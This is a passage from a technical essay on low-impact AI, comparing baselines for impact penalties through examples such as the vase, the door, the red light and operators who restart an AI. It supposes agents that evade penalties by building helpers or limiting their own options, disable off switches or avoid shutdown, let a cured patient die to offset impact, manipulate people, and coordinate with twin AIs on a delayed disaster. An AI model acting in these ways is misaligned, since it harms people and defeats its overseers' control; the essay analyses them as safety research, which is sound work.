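This works only if the agent can't control the helper. If the helper would obey an order to press the red button, the agent's attainable utility would rise as the helper came near. A penalty on gains therefore favours a helper that nobody directs, which is probably the kind people would want least.

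The agent would still be penalized if the helper were going to press the red button anyway, because the agent's attainable utility would rise as the helper approached. But the penalty was supposed to discourage the agent from gaining the ability to do something, and it now discourages only doing it. Armstrong concludes that this mostly neutralizes attainable utility as a way to limit the agent's power.

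Measures that count only losses are harder to undermine with a helper. Suppose the agent has to give its own legs to the helper. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, so a loss-only measure penalizes it unless the helper still follows its orders. Relative reachability in its usual form is such a measure, and Armstrong finds that helpers don't undermine it under the inaction baseline. But Naiff and Goel argue that the agent can still gain power, and that a powerful enough agent can do great damage while keeping every state within reach.

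So under the inaction baseline, the loss-only measures that an agent can't evade by building a helper lead it to disable its off switch. Measures that count gains don't, but the agent can evade them by building a helper. It could even build one and then accept shutdown. Its own abilities would then match the baseline, in which it is also off, so it would be penalized only if the helper achieved one of the measured goals. A list of variables about the world would still show the helper's other effects.

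In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one reader suggested choosing goals that any helper would inevitably achieve, so that building one would always incur a penalty. The reply was that this penalty must also exceed the penalty for the alternatives. Designers will set the penalty's weight low enough to permit some useful plan, and building a helper with fine control over its effects might incur a smaller penalty than any safe plan.

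Extending the measure to cover the helper's abilities would require a definition of a helper, just as a ban on Alice's robot would have. Armstrong's example is a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have done if it had "decided" to turn, but a helper with fixed programming has no more freedom to turn than the boulder does.

Nayebi avoids the question by making the creation of another agent an explicit action and requiring every new agent to inherit the same values. That could work for software if its designers control the command that starts new processes. It wouldn't cover a person the agent persuades to help, which Naiff and Goel treat as the same problem.

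The agent may not need a helper. Armstrong points out that an indexical measure depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the penalty by limiting its own options. In the world with two buttons, an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button, because it could no longer reach that button.

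## When undoing is wanted, and attempts to stop the harmful kind

An agent that puts a rescued vase back on the belt does harm, but people often want a machine to undo something it did. A robot that opens a door on its way out should close it again. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to undo, including the useful ones.

### The patient, the door and the car

Suppose a hospital asks a low-impact AI to cure a cancer patient and rewards it once, on the day the patient is free of the disease. If the AI had done nothing, the patient would have died within a year. After that year, the AI is penalized because the living patient is a deviation from the inaction baseline. It can end the penalty by letting the patient die, for instance by not mentioning a blood clot it has noticed. On a larger scale, an AI might cure cancer for everyone and then kill enough people to bring the world's death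 rate back to its old level.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a milder case, in which an AI has to build its operator a house while keeping its impact low. Normally the operator would move in, which would affect the local economy and the operator's career. All of this counts as impact, so the AI could lower its score by building the house and keeping the operator out. Taylor et al. expect this problem to matter most for large goals such as curing cancer.

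In the other two cases, people want the agent to undo something. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which undoes its own earlier action.

The third case comes from Krakovna's forum post on baselines. A car must travel along a straight road from A to B, where it receives its reward. Once it accelerates, it keeps a constant speed unless it takes another action. There is a red light on the way, and a pedestrian is crossing. The car should brake, which undoes the acceleration.

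### The red light, step by step

The car starts at rest in state s₀. Accelerating takes it to s₁, where it is moving towards the light. If it does nothing in s₁, it runs the light, hits the pedestrian (s₂), and then reaches B (s₃). It could instead brake (s₄), accelerate again once the pedestrian has crossed (s₅), and reach B a step later.

In the inaction baseline, the car never leaves A and the pedestrian is unharmed. If the car hits the pedestrian, the world differs from the baseline in this respect at every later step. Braking avoids that difference, so the agent has a reason to brake.

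On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. In Krakovna's example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase lands, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual fix is to compare two rollouts in which the agent does nothing, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

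For the car, this penalty comes too early. When the car accelerates, the pedestrian dies in the rollout from s₁ but not in the rollout from the parked car, so the agent receives the penalty for the death before it happens. In s₁, doing nothing would kill the pedestrian, so the baseline for that step includes the death and driving on adds no penalty. Braking doesn't remove the earlier penalty. If the measure also penalizes gains, braking adds another penalty, because it saves someone who dies in the baseline.

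The table gives made-up penalties for the two routes. The agent loses 10 points each time the measure counts the pedestrian's death or rescue, and 1 point for the extra step that stopping takes. The figures leave out the penalty for the car's change of position, which is about the same on both routes.

| Baseline | Run the light | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 20 | 1 |
| Stepwise, losses only | 10 | 11 |
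| Stepwise, gains and losses | 10 | 21 |

With the inaction baseline, the penalty for running the light is 20 points because the pedestrian is dead in both s₂ and s₃. With the stepwise baseline, a larger penalty for the death wouldn't help. If the death were penalized by 1,000 points, a loss-only measure would give a penalty of 1,000 for running the light and 1,001 for stopping. If the reward at B were smaller than both penalties, the car would never set off, even though a safe trip was possible.

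In the door case too, the stepwise baseline means the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and leaving the door open then adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, although their earlier paper had favoured the stepwise one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still prefers the stepwise baseline, partly because it doesn't penalize the effects of a single action more than once, but this is also why the agent has no reason to brake at the red light.

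The inaction baseline passes this test only because the car starts at rest. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* considers an AI that takes over the wheel from a human in a moving car. If the AI did nothing from then on, the car would hit and kill the pedestrian, so the inaction baseline includes the death too, and braking wouldn't reduce the AI's penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem with the stepwise baseline when an agent drives a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so the agent is compared with a crashed car and isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggest using a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one without referring to the task.

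### Which effects belong to the task

Krakovna's post proposes that undoing an effect is bad if the effect is part of the task's objective and good if it isn't. The agent opens the door only to reach the store. Letting in a draught or strangers isn't part of the objective, so it is good to undo that effect by closing the door. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking, so undoing that effect is bad.

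The criterion applies to effects, not to whole actions. Suppose a surgical robot cuts a patient open and removes a tumour. The cut and the missing tumour are both deviations from the inaction baseline caused by the same operation. The robot should close the cut but not put the tumour back. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to do both, while the stepwise baseline gives it a reason to do neither.

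Taylor et al. suggest that an AI could use its causal model of the world to tell intended effects from unintended ones. Effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the operator living in the finished house, are probably intended. Other effects, such as the damage to nearby houses if the AI strips them for materials, probably aren't. This test gives the right answer for the patient, because their later life follows from the cure, and for the door, because the draught doesn't follow from reaching the store.

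They acknowledge that the match is imperfect. A collapse caused by bad design follows from building the house, but nobody intended it. Spending money on materials doesn't follow from the finished house, yet the operator will tolerate it. They would therefore also have the AI ask the operator about possible effects. Armstrong and Levinstein's method of conditioning on the intended effect leaves this judgement to the designers, who have to name the benefit beforehand.

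In the comments on Krakovna's post, Armstrong said the red-light case shows that impact measures need more "semantic structure", meaning information about what matters to people, such as that a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that the baseline only has to make the agent undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon. She said the deviation measure should penalize the effect on the pedestrian more, because the pedestrian's death removes more options.

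Another commenter, Koen Holtman, doubted that tuning such a measure could capture how people weigh one human life against those of several cats or pigeons. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some semantic structure. She thought an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world.

Her answer works for the pigeon, where the question is how much an effect matters, but not for the surgical robot, which requires identifying which of two effects was the purpose of the operation. A measure of size can't supply that information, so it has to come from the task reward or a person.

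### Paying for every step the task stays done

Krakovna's main remedy is to keep the inaction baseline, with its incentive to undo everything, and use the task reward to preserve the effects people want. She argues that this is a fair demand on designers because, although they can't list everything an agent should not do, the effects that make up the task are part of what it should do.

In Vase, the agent would get 1 point for every step in which the vase is intact (or off the belt) and 0 otherwise, instead of a single reward for the rescue. Krakovna says this would remove the incentive to offset.

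Whether the agent keeps the vase safe depends on the penalty, βd. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, the agent gets 1 point per step for a safe vase and loses βd, so it gains from keeping the vase safe only if βd is below 1. At a penalty of 0.5, it gains half a point per step and leaves the vase alone. At a penalty of 3, it would lose 2 points per step, so it lets the vase break.

This is still an improvement on the single reward, because a range of weights now makes the agent rescue the vase and keep it safe, which no weight did before. With a constant penalty above that range, the agent doesn't save the vase at all, which a designer can easily notice and correct by lowering β.

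The exact wording of the reward matters outside the gridworld. In Vase, only the belt can break the vase, so rewarding "off the belt" and rewarding "intact" protect it equally well. In a real room, an agent rewarded for getting the vase off the belt could then break it by dropping it on the floor. It would still earn the reward, and the outcome would match the baseline, where the vase also breaks. Rewarding an intact vase prevents that. But a reward for every day the operator's house is standing would not stop the AI from locking the operator out, because the house stands either way.

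The penalty may also grow over time. Suppose the hospital's AI earns 1 point for every year the patient lives. The penalty for the patient's survival is 0.2 points a year at first and grows by 0.1 each year, as the patient goes back to work, starts a company and has children. After eight years the penalty equals the reward, and after that the AI gains by letting the patient die.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raise three objections to this remedy. One is that the states after the task is done can have bad side effects of their own. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue those states despite the side effects.

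Suppose the agent is penalized 3 points per step while the vase is safe, and a designer who isn't sure of this figure sets the reward at 10. The agent then gains 7 points per step. If a visitor is about to knock the vase over, the agent could lock everyone out of the room at a further penalty of 5 points per step and still gain 2. With a reward of 3.5, the agent would gain only half a point per step from a safe vase, so locking the room would not be worthwhile. But the designer would have to know the penalty in advance to set the reward this precisely.

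They also object that many tasks have no distinct finished state for the designer to reward. The agent instead collects rewards at various times during the episode. For example, a robot that sweeps a railway station earns a little for each patch of floor it cleans, while people drop new litter behind it.

Finally, the remedy gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown. If the agent gets a single reward for the rescue, it has only penalties ahead afterward, so it loses nothing by being switched off. If it instead earns a net 0.5 points for each step the vase is safe, shutdown makes it lose 0.5 points for every step it would have kept running. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996 and no time limit, that loss totals 125 points. This gives a designer even more reason to want a measure that protects the off-switch, and the loss-only measures don't protect it when used with the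 inaction baseline.

This objection assumes that the reward stops when the agent is shut down. A designer could define the agent's objective so that an intact vase keeps counting after shutdown. But that would remove the incentive to stay on only if the vase were as safe without the agent as with it. An agent that expected careless visitors would still have an incentive to stay on and guard the vase.

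Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. They call for a new baseline that prevents the harmful kind and permits the useful kind.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

For tasks where nobody can write such a reward, Krakovna also proposes restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. From that state on, the baseline consists of no-ops. She describes the result as a hybrid of the inaction and stepwise baselines.

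In Vase, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase, and the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt. If the agent then does nothing, the vase stays safe in both the actual world and the baseline, so the penalty is zero. Putting the vase back on the belt would now deviate from the baseline. The restart also protects the cured patient, because the new baseline begins on the day of the cure.

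At the door and the red light, the agent has not yet received any reward, so the no-ops still run from the original starting state. In that baseline, the door is shut and the car is parked. The agent therefore still has an incentive to close the door and to brake, and the method gives the right incentive in all four cases.

A newsletter summary described this as setting the baseline to the last rewarded state, but Krakovna pointed out that doing so would make it a starting-state baseline. The difference matters when the environment changes on its own, because a fixed baseline would again give the agent an incentive to interfere with those changes, as in the sushi restaurant.

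The method assumes that rewards are sparse and contain no shaping terms, which are small extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. Suppose the agent earns a point for every metre it travels towards the store. It gets a point on its first step outside, and the baseline restarts with the door open. From then on, the draught and the broken vase are part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to turn back. Designers often use shaping because agents learn slowly from rare rewards, so this assumption could limit where the method works.

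Restarting the baseline also ends the penalty for earlier damage. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 points for each step a vase stays broken, and it breaks one with 20 steps left in the episode, two steps before a reward. With the ordinary inaction baseline it loses 10 points, but if the baseline restarts at the reward it loses only 1. Krakovna says the method still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to penalize delayed effects. Comparing the old and new futures at those points could also cover lasting damage.

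Those rollouts would bring back the problem of the operator's house. When the AI finishes building and receives its reward, the rollout from the new state includes the operator moving in, while the old baseline contains no house. The AI would receive a smaller penalty if it had built the house without a usable entrance. Because of the restart, it would have no reason to evict the operator after the reward, but it would still have a reason to keep the operator out beforehand.

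A patient who needs continuing care would also be at risk, because in the restarted baseline the AI does nothing after the cure, and without its check-ups the patient relapses and dies. Keeping the patient alive then counts as a deviation again until the AI receives another reward. The hospital could reward each check-up, but each restart would protect the patient only until the next check-up is due. Krakovna's post suggests the method but doesn't test it.

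### Changes that people have come to rely on

Krakovna's criterion doesn't depend on how long ago the change happened. Naiff and Goel argue that an incentive to undo recent changes can be useful, as with the door, and that even unwanted undoing may not be too bad over a short period. But reversing old changes could cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them.

Suppose a robot builds a wooden ramp to deliver a piano. The ramp is only a means to the delivery, so by Krakovna's criterion the robot should remove it. Doing so that same afternoon would be right. But if the ramp stays and a neighbour who uses a wheelchair moves in because of it, removing it five years later would be cruel. The inaction baseline doesn't account for the neighbour's decision, because if the robot had never acted, there would have been no ramp to rely on.

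Naiff and Goel mention that the agent may have caused a large change before it started to consider its impact. For example, a company might add an impact penalty to a delivery system that has been running for ten years. If the baseline goes back to the system's first day, the penalty immediately gives the system an incentive to reverse ten years of changes, regardless of the harm. Starting the baseline on the day the company adds the penalty would avoid this, but the same problem would arise with later changes as they aged.

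In one middle course, the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps, τ, and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. This is an inaction baseline that restarts with each new plan. Closing the door falls within the period, so the agent has a reason to do it. The old ramp is already there when each new period begins, so the agent has no reason to remove it.

Harmful undoing can still happen within a period, but a short period gives the agent less to gain. In the earlier example, putting the vase back and having it break took four steps, so an agent that rescues the vase with four or fewer steps left in the period gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

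A short period also misses delayed harm. If the wind usually takes a week to knock over the vase, a one-day period gives the agent no reason to close the door. But a one-week period is too long if the neighbour comes to rely on the ramp within a day, so no single τ handles both cases.

### Taking the clock out of the penalty

The inaction baseline also makes learning harder. A reward has the Markov property if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on how the agent got there. Standard reinforcement learning methods, including the tabular Q-learning used in the Vase tests, rely on this property.

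The inaction baseline breaks this rule because it depends on how much time has passed. Suppose the agent stands next to a rescued vase at step 3, when the vase in the baseline is still on the belt. At step 9 the agent and its vase are in the same place, but the baseline vase has broken, so the penalty is different even though the state is the same. A designer could add the time step to the state, but the Q-learning table for a 20-step episode might then be up to twenty times as large. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state.

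Krakovna suggests two ways to restore the Markov property. The designer could draw one state at random from the do-nothing rollout and use it as the baseline. Or the agent could receive a single penalty at the start, based on comparing a rollout of its own policy with a do-nothing rollout.

The random draw can bring back interference. Suppose the customer in the sushi restaurant eats the dish a quarter of the way through the rollout. The dish is then uneaten in a quarter of the possible baseline states. If the designer draws one of these states and penalizes the agent at every step for differences from it, the agent has the same reason to keep the dish from being eaten as it does with the starting-state baseline.

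A commenter, Flo, asked how the single penalty would simplify learning, since it depends on the agent's whole policy. Krakovna replied that the agent could estimate the penalty from a sample. The agent would choose a random number N, simulate N steps of its own policy and N steps of doing nothing, and compare the two resulting states. Both simulations run for the same number of steps, so the dish is gone from both and the agent has no reason to interfere.

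She added that this requires a complete model of the environment. The inaction baseline by itself requires only a model of what follows from a no-op. An agent without a complete model would have to use the random draw.

The single penalty has another weakness, which appears at the red light. By the time the car reaches s₁, the agent has already received the penalty. Only the reward at B lies ahead, and running the light gets the car there a step sooner. An agent that commits to a whole plan at the start will still brake, because the penalty compares whole plans, but an agent that picks the best action in each state, as Q-learning agents do, will drive on. The change would therefore restore the Markov property for methods like Q-learning but also remove the agent's reason to brake.

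### Paying to lose an option

At the start of the trip, the agent with the single penalty would give up some reward to make sure that it brakes later. Such preferences are called dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent. Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) defines an agent as time-inconsistent between two moments if, at the earlier one, it would give up some reward to limit its own choices at the later one. This is a weakness because others can use it to take reward from the agent without giving it anything useful in return.

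Armstrong's example again uses a blue button for the reward and a red button for the attainable-utility penalty, this time without a helper. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one. The long route takes 46 steps and keeps the robot at least seven squares from the red button.

Armstrong first shows that, with the stepwise baseline, the robot would prevent itself from moving south for a number of turns if doing so had no drawback beyond a single penalty. It could then take the short route without any further penalty.

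Armstrong claims that the same approach works for the inaction baseline, in which the robot stays where it started, seven squares from the red button. The real robot is penalized for getting closer, so if it could easily make itself unable to reach the button in fewer than seven turns, it would do so to reduce the penalty.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot's distance to the red button falls from seven squares to three and rises back to seven over the eight steps. At the closest point, the robot's attainable utility is 0.9³, or 0.73, and the baseline robot's is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the deviation is 0.25. The deviations over the whole route add up to about 0.94. If the robot changed its controls so that reaching the red button always took exactly seven turns, they would add up to zero. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.94β points of reward to lose the option of reaching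 the button sooner, even though it never meant to use that option.

The inconsistency comes from the indexical deviation measure, not the baseline, as Armstrong later concluded. So with Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, the robot would gain nothing by limiting its own choices.

If a designer treats "a robot that can't move south" as a separate state of the world, attainable utility is an ordinary function of the state, and the robot formally counts as time-consistent. It would still disable its own controls on the way to the blue button. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this behaviour could sometimes be useful, because the agent might gain narrow, specialized power instead of general power.

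## What people would do in the world without the machine

People build a machine because they want something from it, so they respond if it fails to start. Bystanders and other road users also behave differently when the machine is absent. The world without the AI therefore depends on human decisions, and some of those decisions make it a poor baseline for measuring the AI's impact.

### Operators who press the button again

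In Armstrong and Levinstein's reference world, the gas has blocked the start signal. They point out in a footnote that the operators would probably question their probability estimates, since something they thought almost impossible has just happened, and would probably turn the AI on again.

The first reaction fills the reference world with bewildered engineers. The second fills it with the same AI, running slightly late. Suppose that after a failure the operators restart the AI with probability q, and that the restarted AI does exactly what it would have done the first time. For any set of values V, the probability without the first start is then:

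P(V|¬X) = q · P(V|X) + (1 − q) · P(V|no AI)

The gap between P(V|X) and P(V|¬X) shrinks to 1 − q times its proper size. If the operators restart the AI 95% of the time, the penalty is a twentieth of what it should be. In the earlier made-up case, a modest plan had u = 0.9 and R = 0.2, and a takeover had u = 1 and R = 1. The table gives the AI's total score for each plan when the penalty weight μ is 2. The last row previews the second of two fixes that Armstrong and Levinstein cite.

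| Situation | Do nothing | Modest plan | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators never restart | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Operators restart 95% of the time | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Same, with the second fix | 0 | 0.025 | −0.05 |

A weight that was safe is no longer safe once the operators are likely to try again. Multiplying μ by twenty would correct the second row, but the designers would need to know q to choose that factor. At q = 0.99, they would need to multiply by a hundred.

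The first fix comes from Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015). The start signal passes through an extra gate, Y, before it reaches the unreliable event X. Gate Y lets the signal through 99% of the time. When the AI fails to start, people can't tell which stage blocked the signal. If X fails once in a million times, Y causes about 99.99% of the failures, so people reasonably assume Y was the cause. A one-in-a-hundred event gives them no reason to doubt their whole picture of the world. The AI distinguishes between the two stages and still measures its impact against the failure of X.

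A 1% chance is also large enough for people to plan for. Armstrong suggests commitments or insurance that would make an immediate second attempt unlikely. The gate alone does not prevent restarts. The operators respond to a failure at X as they would to an ordinary failure at Y, so if they intend to try again the next morning, the AI's reference world still contains the AI. They have to be willing to leave the machine off after a failure, and they will have to do so about one time in a hundred.

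But they can only bind themselves. If an advanced AI failed to start, somebody else would probably conclude that the design didn't work and build a variant. The first AI would then have to predict what the variant would do, while the variant would itself be predicting what people would do if it failed to start, and it isn't clear where the chain would end.

The second fix, from Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), was meant for a different problem, acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate or affect each other cooperate by acting on what each predicts the other will do. In Armstrong's example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. The two reason identically, so each expects the other to make the same choice. They cooperate because each gets ten of the items it values if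 both make the other's items, and only one if both make their own.

Armstrong prevents this cooperation by changing Clippy's score p to p′ = p − E(p|¬X), where ¬X is the event that Clippy was never turned on. Stapley can't see whether Clippy exists, so a cooperating Stapley would make the ten paperclips even if Clippy had never been turned on. If both cooperate, Clippy's new score is therefore 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, for a score of 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's score, both defect.

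Armstrong and Levinstein say designers could adapt this method to stop an AI from taking restarts into account, but don't say how. The most direct adaptation would subtract E(u|¬X) from the task score. A restarted AI would finish the job in 95% of failures, so the first AI would get only 5% of the credit for finishing it. The credit and the penalty then shrink by the same factor, which restores the plans' original order, as the last row of the table shows. This assumes the AI expects a restarted copy to follow the same plan. If a restart is certain, every plan scores zero and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them.

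In the comments on *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong also proposed using trade barriers, or a variant of them, against an AI that deliberately stays idle so that its successor gets a lower μ. This seems workable if the AI is in a sealed room. The designers can't tell an idle AI from one that never started, so they would lower μ in either case, and the subtraction would cancel whatever the successor achieved.

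A commenter on *Acausal trade barriers* worried that an agent could increase its own impact by having its helpers replace everyone else who supplies what it values. The formula seems to prevent this. If Clippy's helpers made the ten paperclips instead of Stapley, Clippy would still score 10 − 10 = 0, because Stapley would have made them if Clippy had never started.

The problem in this case is the choice of reference world. Designers want to know what would happen without the AI, but a world where one signal fails only shows what would happen without the first attempt.

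### Twins with the same deadline

One critic of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal described a scenario in which the obvious precaution of making the operators wait before they try again doesn't help. If the first AI fails to start, the operators start a twin three months later. Whichever AI runs builds a device that destroys the world four months after the first AI was due to start. The ruined world looks much the same in either case, so neither AI has changed the outcome compared with its own absence.

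The fault is partly in how the measure compares the worlds. For the first three months, only one of them contains a device. A measure that compared the worlds at every date would count the device's construction, while one that compared them only at a single date fifty years later would show no difference, because both planets would be equally dead. But comparing every date would penalize the AI only for a hidden device, which might be a small change, and not for what the device does.

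The larger fault is again in the reference world, which contains an AI whose behaviour nobody has specified. Destroying the world counts as an enormous deviation if each AI expects its twin to behave well, but as almost none if each expects its twin to destroy the world. Either expectation would prove correct, so two identical AIs might settle on whichever outcome suits their goal better, as Clippy and Stapley did.

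The disaster also requires each AI to expect another attempt after its own. Suppose the operators credibly commit to at most three attempts. The third AI is measured against a world with no AI at all, so it would receive the full penalty for a disaster and doesn't prepare one. The second is then measured against a world with a well-behaved third AI, and the first against a world with a well-behaved second, so neither of them prepares a disaster either. This reasoning starts from the last AI, so it doesn't work when the series of attempts is open-ended.

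The critic also considered operators who respond to a failure by using some other safety method. The critic argued that if that method works, they never needed the low-impact AI, and if it doesn't, the reference world is ruined and the low-impact AI will try to match it. The first claim is too strong, since a safe alternative could arrive too late to deflect an asteroid. The second is right, and operators can test any fallback plan by asking whether they would be content for the AI to reproduce its results. Leaving the machine off passes this test as long as nobody else starts one.

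A second AI that will run whatever happens to the first doesn't affect the comparison because, as Armstrong told a commenter on *Reduced impact AI*, it appears both in the world given X and in the world given ¬X. If people build the second AI because the first one worked, he added, they must learn of that success only through the exempted output channel. Otherwise, the second AI will count as an effect of the first.

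### Charging an agent for other people's choices

Bystanders react to what a working machine does, unlike operators, who react to its absence. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a high shelf to a low one to get at a box. A worker who couldn't reach the high shelf then picks up the vase and drops it. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have stayed out of the worker's reach, so the inaction baseline counts the breakage as part of the robot's impact.

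A penalty of this kind gives the robot a reason to control the worker. Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it avoids having effects itself and also stops people from having them. The incentive grows with the number of people who respond to the robot. If a manager reorganizes the shifts because the robot is fast, every new shift is a deviation from the baseline, and the robot would get a smaller penalty if it could keep the manager to the old rota.

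One objection is that holding people to what they would have done without the agent is itself a large effect, so the penalty might lead the agent to avoid undue influence on them. Whether it does probably depends on how large a deviation the control requires. The penalty discourages crude control, such as locking the manager in an office, more than quiet control. Leaving one line out of a performance report might be a tiny deviation, yet it could keep the whole warehouse on its old schedule.

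The stepwise baseline removes some of the agent's incentive to prevent people's reactions. The agent still incurs a penalty in advance for the reactions it can foresee, but once it has moved the vase, it gains nothing by preventing them.

A more elaborate alternative tries to exclude people's free choices from the measurement entirely. For each step of the agent's plan, it identifies the effects that would follow only if the agent took that step instead of stopping. The simulated people respond to what they have seen the agent do, because they have a right to change their minds. An effect counts once, and only if it also occurs when the agent completes the plan. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is not penalized, even though stopping halfway would have broken the vase. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not the number of people, but the method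 assumes that the agent can identify everyone involved and predict their behavior perfectly.

If the design works, it creates the opposite danger, because an agent that isn't penalized for people's choices can get people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. It could persuade or threaten the worker into smashing the vase. The design's inventor conceded this, noting that holding an agent responsible for every human reaction gives it a reason to restrict people, but holding it responsible for none is safe only if people can't be corrupted. A measure would have to distinguish a worker who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who watched the robot and then decided to break it, and that seems hard to do without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

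The same problem appears when the variable is a person's values. One proposed definition of manipulation compares what people value with what they would have valued if the AI had taken no action. By this definition, an AI that discusses the history of philosophy with someone may be manipulating them. Worse, suppose a propagandist would have won the person over without the AI. Protecting the person would then move their values away from the baseline, so the AI has a reason to let the propaganda through, or even to supply it if the propagandist falls ill.

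The reply to this objection accepts it and suggests comparing values over one moment at a time. The AI imagines that it has a tiny chance, say 1 in 10³⁰, of freezing for the next minute, and asks what the person would value during that minute. A person's values barely change in a minute, so the AI could build them a fortress against propaganda if they asked for one. But this stepwise baseline may miss influence that takes effect later.

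In the vase case, the reference world is the right one, because the worker would have left the vase alone. The error is in the comparison, which counts every difference between the two worlds against the agent, regardless of who chose it.

### A driver who never left the garage

Two researchers who work on impact measures disagreed about the right baseline for a human driver. If inaction means doing nothing from this moment on, the baseline is a crash, as it was for the agent on the winding road. One of the researchers therefore preferred a baseline in which the driver had never left the garage.

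The other asked why inaction should begin in the garage. In reinforcement learning, the start of the episode is an obvious choice, but a person's life has no episodes. He also pointed out that if other drivers had all stayed at home, the roads would be empty. Compared with that, a motorist would feel an impact from them all day because they keep him from driving at 120 miles per hour, and people don't think of impact that way.

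He suggested that the baseline be what the affected person had expected the driver to do. His colleague replied that this is just as hypothetical, and that people often can't say what they expected. Someone surprised by a friend may also feel that they should have expected it. He agreed that nobody could turn his baseline into code, and he offered it only as an account of what feels like an impact to people. He thought there might be no natural baseline.

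For a machine that runs for years, what everyone else does in the reference world depends on the starting date. One example is a driverless taxi approaching a junction after ten years in service.

| When inaction begins | The taxi | People in that world |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | Never leaves the depot | Have kept their own cars |
| This morning | Never leaves the depot | Wait at the kerb and phone for another taxi |
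| This second | Rolls into the junction | Brake and swerve |

Each row is useful for answering a reasonable question. A city deciding whether to license taxis might want the first, a passenger comparing today's service with none might want the second, and an engineer checking the next braking decision might want a version of the third with a safer default than rolling on. The mistake is to assume that "the agent did nothing" describes only one reference world. Restarting the baseline at each reward or after a fixed period, as in the previous section, sets a date without justifying it.

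The empty roads are a separate problem with the comparison, since they appear only if the baseline removes all the drivers at once. Suppose a road flows freely with 100 cars and jams with more. If there are 101 cars, removing any one of them clears the jam, so each driver is responsible for the whole jam. If there are 102, removing one leaves the road jammed, so no driver is responsible for any of it. The delayed devices work the same way, since removing one AI leaves the other to cause the disaster.

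The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, would split the jam equally in both cases. It averages how much each participant adds over every order in which they could have arrived. The inventor of the step-by-step method thought something like it might be needed to divide responsibility between an agent and the people around it. But it greatly increases the number of missing worlds, because applying it requires knowing what would happen with every possible group of drivers on the road. With 102 different drivers, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ such groups.

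## Predicting a world that never happened

Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein use this example to argue that a large effect is not always a high impact, because many trivial things could have swung an election that close. They therefore want the penalty R to count only effects that the AI could have predicted.

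Comparing probabilities distinguishes an election the AI steered from one it did not, even when the breakfast and the winner are the same. If the AI assigns Alice a 50% chance of winning whatever it serves, her chance is the same given X (the AI is on) and given ¬X (it is off), so the election adds nothing to R. If the AI has learned that this voter always favours Alice after apricots, serving apricots raises Alice's chance from 50% to nearly 100%, and R rises to about 0.5.

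Armstrong and Levinstein add that the AI's limited foresight helps here. An AI that can't predict a chaotic process will assign similar probabilities to its outcomes in both worlds, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But an AI also receives no penalty for a disaster it failed to foresee.

### The weather after six weeks

In a chaotic process, tiny differences grow until they dominate. Suppose the gap between two weather patterns doubles every two days. If the heat of a robot's motor changes the air temperature by a millionth of a degree, the gap reaches a full degree after 40 days. Some time later, the weather with the robot resembles the weather without it no more than it resembles the weather on the same date in another year. Storms then occur in one world but not the other, which changes harvests and flights.

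A deviation measure that compares one actual state with one baseline state would count all of this. A robot that delivered one parcel and a robot that demolished the warehouse would get similar penalties, because both would change the weather everywhere. The longer the period, the less the penalty would depend on what the robot did.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, the air pressure in Dhaka, is part of the weather, so coarse-graining alone doesn't solve this. Comparing probabilities does, because the best forecast for Dhaka six weeks ahead is the usual range for the season, with or without the robot.

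The same fading can hide real harm. Armstrong and Levinstein count an action as low impact if its effects disappear into a chaotic process. But an AI's mistake could make a family lose their home without changing any forecast of the world fifty years later.

### Conditioning, intervening and replaying

The phrase "if the AI had been off" can mean three different things, and they can give different reference worlds.

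Armstrong and Levinstein condition on ¬X. They ask what the world is probably like, given the information that the start signal failed. That information can also be evidence about the cause of the failure. Suppose storms occur on one day in a hundred, and the gas blocks one signal in a thousand during a storm but only one in a million otherwise. The probability of a storm given ¬X is then:

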